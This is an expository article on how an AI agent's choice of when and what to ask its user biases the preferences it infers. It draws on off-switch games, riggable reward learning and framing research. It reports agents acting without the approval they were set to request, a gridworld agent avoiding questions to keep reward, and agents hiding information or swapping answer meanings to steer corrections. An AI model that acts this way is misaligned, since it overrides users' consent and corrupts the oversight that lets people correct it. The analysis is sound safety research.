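# How an AI agent's choice of what to ask its user changes the preferences it infers

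## An agent that learns what its user wants and decides when to ask

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, filling in forms and spending money. People who hand over a task seldom spell out everything they care about, so developers have built agents that estimate a user's preferences from her earlier words and choices. Most agents can also ask a person to decide instead of acting, which is called *escalation*. An agent's *query policy* is the rule that determines when it asks, whom it asks, what it asks about and how it words the question.

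The user's answer to such a request settles the decision at hand and gives the agent evidence for later decisions, including those it will make without asking. An agent that decides what to ask and when therefore controls part of the evidence it learns from.

Suppose an assistant books travel and makes purchases for one user, Ruth. It has access to her calendar and payment card. From her past answers, it estimates how much she would pay for a direct flight, how much she minds a six o'clock departure, and whether she cares about a refundable fare. This estimate is the *inferred preference*, which may differ from what Ruth wants. At each step, the assistant can act (buy the ticket), ask Ruth, or halt without buying it. It stores its requests and her answers in an *approval log*.

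### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a person cannot write down her own utility function correctly, so the machine has to infer it from what she does. If Ruth pays €60 extra for a direct flight, avoiding the change of planes was worth at least €60 to her that day.

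People also make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who usually picks the better option and errs mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, she lets an action of utility U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. She almost never errs when β is near zero, and chooses almost at random when it is very large.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that a seat upgrade, net of its price, is worth +40 or −40 to Ruth, and takes β to be 20. She would then approve a good upgrade with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.12. One approval raises the assistant's confidence that she likes upgrades from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. But if Ruth approves everything without reading it, she is as likely to approve a bad upgrade as a good one, and the estimate should stay at 0.50 however many approvals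 arrive. What the assistant infers from the same approvals therefore depends on how it assumes Ruth answers.

Working systems already make inferences of this kind. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would let an agent access a piece of data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 66.9% of the time without the user's earlier permissions. Between one and four past decisions improved accuracy by 10.8%. An agent can infer its query policy in the same way. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can infer from a conversation how often a user wants to confirm things. Agents that took such preferences into account scored 18.5% higher on matching them, but the users were simulated by language models, so the result has not been tested with people. Wu and colleagues did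 study people, but their accuracy figure measures how well the model predicted people's answers, which it could do very well even if people didn't mean them.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game shows clearly when asking is worthwhile, but only under strict conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised it to study when a machine would let a person switch it off, but its structure fits any choice between acting and asking. The machine moves first. It can carry out an action of uncertain utility U, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

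Acting at once yields the expected utility E[U], and halting yields 0. If the machine waits and the person is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the better of the other two, and it is strictly more whenever the machine assigns some probability to both helping and harming her. Waiting has this advantage because her answer reveals the sign of U before anything irreversible happens, and free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

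Here is the calculation for a hotel the assistant might book, with invented numbers. The last column is for the case where Ruth gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the stakes.

| The assistant's belief about the hotel | Book at once | Halt | Ask a reliable Ruth | Ask an erring Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +50, 40% chance of −100 | −10 | 0 | 30 | 23 |
| 95% chance of +50, 5% chance of −100 | 42.5 | 0 | 47.5 | 42.25 |

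An unsure assistant gains a great deal by asking Ruth. A confident one gains a little by asking if she is reliable, but does slightly better to book without her if she makes mistakes. An assistant that was certain would gain nothing by asking, even if Ruth never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so nobody would want the child to be able to switch it off. Designers can't simply make the machine as unsure as possible, because past a certain point extra uncertainty makes it defer more and achieve less. This loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

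All of this rests on the model's assumption that the probability of the person allowing an action depends only on the action's utility to her. The wording of the request doesn't affect that probability, and neither does the number of requests she has already handled that morning. Her utility is also fixed before the game begins, and the machine cannot change it. For Ruth, this means that her preferences and reliability are the same however the assistant asks.

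The result depends on that assumption. Asking is valuable only because her answer depends on U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if her answer has no connection with U, waiting is never better than the best alternative. Once wording and timing matter, the agent has many ways to ask, some more likely than others to end in a yes, and the theorem doesn't cover how to choose among them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as a simple model of richer situations, including ones with deception and repeated interaction, and leave the sequential case to later work. Later papers relax other parts of the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first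 communicates her preferences and the machine estimates her utilities from the message. That paper also names repeated interaction as a next step. But the travel assistant already deals with Ruth every week, and each request can affect how she reads the next one.

### How current agents ask for approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026 and finds that 15 pause for approval while working. Many of these are coding tools, but the same design choices arise for a travel assistant.

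Agents differ most in what triggers a question to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before every action in its default mode. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox (an isolated workspace) and asks when it needs access to anything outside. Other systems ask when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns, when its estimated risk passes a threshold, or when a rule written by the user requires it. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate when its confidence drops too low, which is close to the logic of the off-switch game.

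The user may then see only a bare question, as in the default prompts of ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, the raw text of a command, or a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after the change. The most detailed displays come with rarer requests, such as approval of a whole plan, while the prompt is usually a single line of code. Most people can't tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script, which looks routine, though approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

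The replies a system accepts also affect what the log records. Some systems accept only allow or deny. Most commonly, there is also a button that extends the permission for the session or permanently. A few let the user edit the action before approving it, or attach a comment. A user who can only say yes or no cannot record "yes, but only this once, because I'm late", which may be exactly what a learning agent needs to know.

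In most of these designs, a developer or the user fixes the query policy in advance, and the agent cannot choose its questions to suit itself. Michael and Roesner (2026) found exceptions when they tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", approved the creation of an email draft without notifying the user. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. This reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but the behaviour shows that the software decided for itself whether a question was necessary. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions and opened Gmail unasked.

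### Selective asking, framing and preference shift

Suppose the assistant's log contains ten requests to add a seat with extra legroom for €45, all approved. The assistant concludes that Ruth wants the seat on every flight. It may be right, but at least three other situations would produce the same log.

In one of them the assistant asked only about overnight flights. Ruth does want the room on those, and she answered truthfully each time. On a two-hour hop she would have refused, but on short flights the assistant took the ordinary seat and never raised the matter. This is *selective asking*: it changes the estimate and leaves the user as she was. (Theorists call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, in expectation, which reward function, or scoring rule for outcomes, it ends up learning.)

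Or the assistant may have asked about every kind of flight, but with the box for extra legroom already ticked. Ruth had to untick it to keep the ordinary seat, and she usually left it ticked. If the box had started empty, she would usually have left it empty, even though the seats and prices were the same. A *framing effect* is a change in the answer caused by wording, order or default while the options stay the same. Ruth's tastes have not changed, and she would give a different answer tomorrow if the form were designed differently.

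In the remaining history, Ruth did not care about legroom when the assistant began. It booked the roomier seats anyway, and after a year of them the ordinary ones feel cramped. She would now pay the €45 however the question was worded, and she would tell a travel agent the same. This is a *preference shift*, a lasting change in what the user wants. The estimate is accurate in this case because Ruth's preference has changed to match it. The assistant's bookings have also changed the answers it later learns from, which machine-learning researchers call auto-induced distributional shift.

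The log cannot distinguish these histories because it contains only the assistant's requests and Ruth's answers. Detecting selective asking would require information about the flights the assistant didn't ask about. Detecting a framing effect would require presenting the same choice to Ruth in another form, and detecting a preference shift would require a record of her tastes from before the first booking. An eleventh approval obtained in the same way would fit every history equally well, so a longer log of this kind increases confidence without justifying the increase.

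Inattention produces the same series of approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were much alike. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. These are self-reports from volunteers in one profession, and they show a change in attention, not in what people want. Still, they cast doubt on the assistant's assumption about β and suggest that β rises as requests accumulate.

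An agent sometimes needs to ask about choices its user has not noticed, and an answer is not suspect just because it would not exist without the question. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a web-browsing agent to four blind and low-vision people for a week and collected their requests, which included shopping and travel bookings. Of 576 feasible requests, 107 left out something essential, such as a travel date, and 75 fitted several options equally well. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap bottles without mentioning the other flavours. Participants were later interviewed about such cases, and in 95% of the cases they had not realised there was a choice to make. That percentage comes from only four people, but the problem is a familiar one.

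Peng and colleagues then built an agent, Morae, that pauses at such points and lists the differences. On test tasks that called for a pause, it succeeded 65.6% of the time, against 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. Another ten blind and low-vision participants made choices that suited their preferences better when they used Morae. A user who learns from the agent that there are three flavours may have had no preference among them before. In that case, the agent's question prompted her to form one, and she benefited from doing so.

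## How the choice of question can decide what the agent learns

An agent can misjudge its user's preferences without any motive to do so. Suppose Ruth's assistant considers 1,000 possible purchases in a year. It asks her about the 800 it expects her to want and drops the 200 that look doubtful, so as not to bother her. Ruth approves 760 of the 800 requests, but if asked, she would have approved only 60 of the other 200.

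The approval rate in the log is 95%, but Ruth would have approved 820 of the 1,000 purchases, or 82%. She answered every question truthfully, and the assistant had a considerate reason for skipping some questions. The error comes from treating the 800 logged cases as a fair sample of the 1,000.

Collecting more answers would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, from about 1.5 percentage points with 800 answers to 0.5 with 8,000.

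The bias can also go the other way. An assistant that follows the logic of the off-switch game asks when it is unsure, so its log contains mostly doubtful cases. If the assistant had asked Ruth only about the 200 doubtful purchases, it would have recorded a 30% approval rate and concluded that she is hard to please.

If the assistant trusts the 95% and makes all 1,000 purchases the following year without asking, it will expect 50 of them to be unwanted. The actual number will be 180, and 140 of those will come from the group it never asked about.

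### How an estimate removes the questions that could correct it

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that decides when to ask the programmer a question based partly on her past approvals. It scores each action it proposes on factors such as the size of the change and how often she has approved or refused similar ones, and it updates the scoring after every decision she makes. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a line in a summary, and only those below 0.20 prompted a question. If the programmer's approval rate reaches 90%, the agent also infers that she prefers fewer check-ins and stops showing her low-risk plans before it starts work.

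Under that rule, the agent would ask less at a logged rate of 95% but not at the true rate of 82%. Ordinary use might be enough to cross the threshold, since Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

An agent that asks too often has more chance to correct its mistakes than one that asks too seldom. When the agent asks an unnecessary question, the user approves, and the agent learns from the approval not to ask it again. When it fails to ask a necessary question, it learns nothing unless the user notices the action afterwards and complains. Without intervention, the agent therefore tends to stop asking unnecessary questions but continue to omit necessary ones.

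Hedwig has some protection against this because it enforces fixed prohibitions whatever the history, and the programmer can withdraw a permission it has learned. Shukla and colleagues gave it the history of an invented permissive programmer, who had approved 19 of 20 actions, and it still asked 4 times over 11 operations. With a cautious programmer's history, it asked 6 times. These were single runs on synthetic decisions without users, so the results don't show whether either frequency would suit a real programmer.

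The same difficulty affects the permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built. Their participants could answer a request with "always", "never", or a yes or no for this occasion and a wish to be asked again. On average they chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on these lasting answers, so its accuracy figures leave out more than half of the decisions. In practice an assistant would also meet requests that people want to be asked about again, and it would have to recognise them before it could leave them to the user.

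The predictor did best on the 25.9% of requests about which it was most confident, where it was right 94.4% of the time. About one in eighteen of these predictions was still wrong. If the agent let the predictor decide these requests and asked the user only about the rest, the user would never see the questions that could reveal those errors.

The subjects that come up first also matter. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. One participant shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused for shopping, finance and social ones, and the predictor was right about this person only 49.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the pattern from the subjects that dominated its history to the others. An assistant that had asked Ruth mainly about films could wrongly apply her answers to requests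 about her bank account.

A stored preference can also stop an agent from asking about unrelated matters. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five language models saved notes about a user and then asked them questions, 20 of which depended on the user's own priorities. When the notes contained only neutral facts, the models picked an option without setting out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With one added note saying that the user preferred short, simple answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this in 38% of answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%. When asked with that note whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini simply recommended the train, so the user lost the chance to weigh the options herself.

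An agent can even save a preference that the user never expressed. When Cahyono planted a line in a web page that the user wanted summarised, Gemini and DeepSeek saved it as the user's own wish every time, then chose for her in 80% and 95% of these cases respectively. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not change their answers, so the fault is avoidable. The experiment tested answers in a chat, not requests for approval. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. A further test with a simulated user found little sign that the omissions led to worse decisions.

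Many products offer a button that extends an approval to a whole session, which reduces the problem by marking which approvals the user means to last. Salerno and colleagues ask for a similar distinction among refusals, because a user who says no may be rejecting a single command or the whole approach.

A log of answers can't show how well a query policy handles the cases it doesn't ask about. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *READY or Not*, a study of 750 audits of medical records where they know the correct verdicts in advance. They choose a rule for referring audits to a clinician, then test it unchanged on new cases, including those the rule doesn't refer. Ruth's preferences aren't known in advance, so somebody would have to ask her about purchases that the assistant would otherwise have dropped, for example by picking some at random.

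### Why a correct model of the user prevents steering

Choosing questions selectively misleads an agent only if the agent ignores how it chose them. An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule and correctly models how the user answers each question can't expect to move its belief in a chosen direction by picking one question over another.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that Ruth wants extra legroom on every flight. If she does, there is a 95% chance she will approve it, whichever flight the assistant mentions. If she doesn't, the chance is 5% for a two-hour flight but 80% for an overnight one.

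If the assistant asks about the short flight, it expects approval with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. Approval would raise its belief from 0.30 to 0.89, and refusal would lower it to 0.02. If it asks about the overnight flight, it expects approval with probability 0.845, so approval would teach it little, raising its belief only to 0.34. Refusal would lower its belief to 0.10. For either question, the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.30, which is where the assistant started.

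This holds for any question. Write θ for "Ruth wants legroom on every flight". Then:

Σ P(answer | question) × P(θ | answer, question) = P(θ), summed over the possible answers.

Each product on the left is the probability that both θ is true and Ruth gives that answer. Summing these products over all answers gives the probability that θ is true. The expected posterior (the belief after the answer) therefore equals the prior (the belief before it). The proof assumes that asking doesn't change what Ruth wants, and that the assistant chooses its question using only what it already knows.

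In the case of the 1,000 purchases, an assistant with a correct model would expect approval rates of 95% in the group it asks about and 30% in the other. After 760 approvals out of 800, it would still estimate an overall approval rate of 82%.

The guarantee applies only to the assistant's own expectation. If its model of Ruth is wrong, someone who knows her better could predict which way each question will shift the assistant's beliefs. The assistant can also still choose how much to learn. It learns almost nothing from the overnight question, so if it asked only such questions it would stay ignorant, although it could not lead itself to a conclusion it preferred.

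Simpler rules don't provide the guarantee. One such rule interprets every answer as if it were about a short flight. Another treats any answer as conclusive, so that a yes moves the belief to 1 and a no moves it to 0. The table gives the assistant's expected belief after asking, starting from 0.30.

| How the assistant uses the answer | Asks about a short flight | Asks about an overnight flight |
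|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, allowing for which flight it was | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bayes' rule, treating every flight as short | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| An approval settles the matter | 0.32 | 0.85 |

Under either shortcut, the assistant can more than double the belief it expects to end up with by asking about the overnight flight. If it also gains from reaching that conclusion, perhaps because an expensive seat counts towards its score, it has a reason to choose that question, and the bias is no longer accidental.

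### The child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. The complete record of the agent's actions and observations in an episode is a history, h. A reward function R gives each history a score, and a learning process gives the probability P(R | h) that R is the right reward function given h. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of Σ P(R | h) × R(h), summed over the reward functions. Because its actions are part of h, they help determine which reward function scores them.

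A small flaw in the setup can be enough to give an agent a reason to manipulate its user. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to tell the user the password.

The main example is a child choosing a career. The child scores 10 under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor reward function, because banking is the easier way to earn reward. The child asks either the mother or the father, and the first answer settles which reward function is right. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents would say.

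Suppose the parents agree, and the child thinks it equally likely that both would answer "banker" and that both would answer "doctor". Asking either parent only reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there is a fixed assignment P(R | μ) of reward functions to possible worlds μ such that, after every history:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible worlds.

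The agent's actions can change which world it believes it is in, but not which reward function belongs to each world.

Now suppose the child is certain that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer. This process is *riggable*, meaning that the expected reward function at the end depends on the agent's policy. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same for every policy, from every point in the episode.

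A process can be unriggable and still influenceable. Suppose the parents answer independently and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the choice doesn't change the expected reward function. But in the world where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking the right career, while asking the father makes medicine the right one. No fixed assignment of a right career to that world can fit both answers, so the process is influenceable.

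The rule is the same in all three cases, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ. The same problem could arise at Ruth's company if her colleague Daniel can also approve her hotels. A rule that accepts the first approval from either of them is harmless if they always agree. But if the assistant can predict that Daniel will approve the expensive hotel and Ruth won't, the rule lets the assistant determine the outcome by choosing whom to ask.

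### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the same argument as for the expected posterior. If the world determines the reward function, no policy can change what the agent will learn about it on average. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same predictions about what the agent will observe and the same expected reward function after each history. The same behaviour is therefore best under both processes.

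The converse is only partly reassuring, because the equivalent process may use reward functions that nobody proposed. For the parents with independent answers, the equivalent process assigns the world where both would answer "banker" a reward of one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. This gives the correct averages, but neither parent recommended that combination.

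Armstrong and colleagues also describe an unriggable process that leads to plainly bad behaviour. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. Normally it is rewarded for winning with that colour, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Either way, the chance that its reward is for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent does best by reversing the rule and losing on purpose, since losing is much easier than winning. The travel assistant could do the equivalent if its form let it swap the meanings of the yes and no boxes without telling Ruth. If she says yes half the time, the approval rate in the log stays at one half even though every answer in it is wrong, so checking the average would not reveal the swap.

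Riggable processes also allow something worse, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. An agent does this when it follows one policy although another would be sure to give a better result under every reward function it might end up with. In the example where the child is certain that the parents disagree, suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child still asks her and scores 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would lead to the doctor function and a score of 1. But the penalty applies whichever career is right, so asking the father would give a score 1 higher under either reward function.

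When the learning process is unriggable, all policies lead to the same expected reward function, so a policy that is worse than another under every candidate function is also worse on average and is never the best choice. When the process is riggable, the agent may score the two policies with different reward functions, so the policy that is worse under every candidate can still get the higher score.

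Some riggable processes produce no sacrifice with their current reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when it would produce a sacrifice under some relabelling of those functions. A relabelling replaces each function with another and preserves mixtures, so an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements. A process that produces no sacrifice in one application may therefore produce one with different rewards. The theorem doesn't show how likely those rewards are in practice.

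### Three bad decisions in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then put the career example on a small grid. The agent starts next to the father and two squares from the mother, with money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if banking is right, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if medicine is right. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half, regardless of what the agent could predict about the answers.

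They compared this standard agent with a benchmark agent, for which the right career is the one that the mother would name if asked. Both learned by trial and error, in 1,000 separate runs. The policies they settled on had these values:

| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Benchmark agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
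| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to answer "banker", the benchmark agent walks straight to the money and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent takes five moves instead of one because its learning process makes banking certain only after she answers. It therefore asks her first, which is pointless because it can already predict her answer.

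A travel assistant would behave like this if it earned full credit only for purchases with a recorded approval. It would interrupt Ruth to ask about a hotel it already knew she wanted. She might still value being asked, and an employer might need the approval for its accounts. The gridworld includes no such benefits, so the wasted moves there achieve nothing. A designer who wants a record of consent should treat that as a separate aim from learning preferences, because a yes that the assistant could already predict gives it no new evidence of what Ruth wants.

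When both parents are sure to answer "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, its learning process gives banking a probability of one half, so it estimates the value of taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would remove the chance of the large reward. Medicine is the right career, so the standard agent's true score is −0.1, while the benchmark agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

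The corresponding assistant expects Ruth to refuse an expensive hotel, so it books the hotel without asking her. In the off-switch game, an agent that expected a refusal would have halted or asked, because its own prediction counted as evidence. Here only Ruth's answer counts as evidence, so the assistant gains by not asking.

One of the programmers Salerno and colleagues interviewed described something similar. After the programmer refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. This is one person's recollection, and Salerno and colleagues caution that an agent may find a legitimate alternative after a refusal. The account doesn't show that the agent avoided a question to protect its score.

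When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer and it expects just as much encouragement from him as from the mother. He answers "banker" half the time, so the agent averages 5.2 by its own measure. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career by the mother's standard and scores −0.3, which brings its true average down to 2.45. The benchmark agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

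For Ruth's assistant, Daniel is in the father's position if he answers within a minute and she takes an hour. The assistant asks him about her hotel and follows his advice. If Daniel approves as often as Ruth does, the log will show a normal approval rate, even though he is often wrong about individual hotels. This error is harder to detect than many suspicious approvals, and it can arise simply because the assistant is trying to save time.

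These results follow from arithmetic on the rewards that Armstrong and colleagues chose, and the simulations confirm that a standard learning algorithm finds the policies. They don't show how often real agents behave this way. To do so, an agent needs both a rule that its own questions can change and an objective that rewards changing it. Hedwig's approval threshold may be such a rule, but Hedwig decides when to ask from estimated risk and fixed triggers, and Shukla and colleagues don't train it to seek approvals. Hedwig can still draw the wrong conclusions from its history, as the assistant did from the 1,000 purchases, without any incentive to choose misleading questions. It could acquire that incentive if a developer trained it to finish more tasks with fewer refusals.

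Permission systems often deliberately make an agent ignore answers it can already predict. If the agent could act on its own prediction that Ruth would approve, it wouldn't need to wait for her, so the system accepts only a real click. It is reasonable to require a click before the agent acts, but this becomes a problem when the click is also the agent's only evidence of what Ruth wants.

### Learning processes that people can change

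Armstrong and colleagues warn, without proving it, that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People change an agent's goals in response to what it does and what it tells them, so its actions affect the expected reward function at the end. If Ruth can withdraw the assistant's permission to book restaurants whenever a bill annoys her, the assistant can keep the permission by choosing good restaurants or by making the bills hard to find.

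To avoid this, designers would have to settle a lot before the agent starts. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can't stretch. Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open and suggest looking for compromises that are nearly unriggable but easier to specify and modify. They also show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what people would have said under a fixed default policy, as in the benchmark agent.

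The warning is a problem for anyone who wants people to stay in control, because being able to correct an agent while it works is one of the main protections against a badly specified goal. The process can still be uninfluenceable if the assistant treats Ruth's withdrawal of permission as evidence about a preference she already had, since hiding the bills would then only deprive it of information. But the assistant then has to model correctly when and why she makes corrections, and if it is confident that she is mistaken, it may give her correction little weight.

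If the assistant must instead obey Ruth's corrections, she can overrule it however confident it is, but it can then gain by influencing what she commands. That risk may be acceptable for a travel assistant with a small budget and bills that she can easily read. The formal definition doesn't settle whether it is, because it classes a process as riggable whether the agent can shift the expected outcome slightly or reverse it entirely.

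## How wording, defaults and repeated requests change what people approve

In the career example, each parent gives the same answer no matter how the child words the question or how often the child asks it. Real people are less consistent. Ruth's answer can depend on how the assistant words a request, which box it has already ticked, and how many requests she has dealt with that day.

When people change their answers in this way, their preferences have not shifted. Most experiments in this area measure changes in people's answers, and very few could detect whether their preferences had changed.

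### Preferences that depend on the question

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72%) chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was worded as "400 people will die".

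How people are asked to state a preference can matter as much as how the options are described. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

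A common explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the size of the prize when naming a price. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. If so, Ruth might pick the quiet hotel when the assistant asks her to choose, but name a higher price for the one with the rooftop pool when it asks what each is worth to her. Repeating either question would only get the same answer again.

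*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. Roughly, this means that if half of people would tick an empty box, about three quarters would leave a pre-ticked one ticked. The effect varied a great deal between studies, and some found no effect.

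The average of 0.68 may also be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options themselves. The average effect almost vanished after the correction for publication bias. The collection mixed defaults with reminders and other methods, so this result doesn't settle how strong defaults are, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 0.68.

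Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations for default effects, and what the assistant can infer from Ruth leaving the box for extra legroom ticked depends on which one applies. She may have left it to save herself the effort of changing it, in which case the assistant has learned almost nothing about whether she wants extra legroom. She may have taken the tick as a recommendation, so that her answer reflects her trust in the assistant. Or she may have felt that the seat was already hers and that unticking the box meant giving it up.

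Other researchers think that people do have stable preferences and that framing mostly obscures them. The economist Charles Plott (1996) called this the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people's early answers are erratic because they are still learning what they want through practice and feedback. John List (2003) found some support for it among traders of sports memorabilia. Inexperienced traders were reluctant to swap an item they had just been given for another of similar value, while experienced traders were much less reluctant. Lichtenstein and Slovic found evidence against the hypothesis when they repeated their betting experiment in a Las Vegas casino. The gamblers played for their own money, and the reversals persisted.

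Each view probably fits some of Ruth's choices. She has taken enough six o'clock flights to know what she thinks of them, so the wording or a bad morning best explains an odd answer about one. She may have no opinion about insurance that covers a cancelled concert.

The assistant can treat wording as a known source of error in her flight answers and correct for it, but she may have had no preference about the insurance before she was asked. For the insurance, it should instead store her answer with the question that produced it, and ask again before applying that answer to anything else.

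Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) suggest a way to tell these cases apart in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. They treat a choice as revealing a preference when the person would make it under either frame, and they leave open what people prefer if their choice changes with the frame. If Ruth takes the legroom whether the box starts ticked or empty, she very likely wants it. If her answer follows the box, the assistant has learned only that the default affects her choice. With one user, the test requires asking twice, and she may repeat her first answer just to be consistent.

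### What a favourable wording does to the estimate

Suppose the assistant could buy household supplies automatically, and it puts the chance that Ruth wants this at 0.5. It can ask neutrally ("Should I buy these without checking with you?") or favourably ("Shall I take this off your hands, as I do for most people?"). With neutral wording, 70% of people who want automatic purchases say yes, and so do 20% of those who don't. With favourable wording, the figures are 90% and 60%. All of these numbers are invented. For 100 people, half of whom want automatic purchases, they give the following:

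| | Neutral wording | Favourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Want automatic purchases and say yes | 35 | 45 |
| Want them and say no | 15 | 5 |
| Don't want them and say yes | 10 | 30 |
| Don't want them and say no | 40 | 20 |

If Ruth says yes to the neutral question, the assistant should believe with probability 35/45 = 0.78 that she wants automatic purchases. If she says no, the probability is 15/55 = 0.27. A yes to the favourable question is weaker evidence, because many people who don't want the purchases also agree. The probability is then only 45/75 = 0.60 after a yes, and 5/25 = 0.20 after a no.

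An assistant that ignores wording interprets the answer to the favourable question as if it had asked the neutral one. It gets a yes three times in four, so its expected belief after the answer is 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.65. If the assistant models the wording correctly, its expected belief is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, which equals its starting belief, as the rule about expected posteriors requires.

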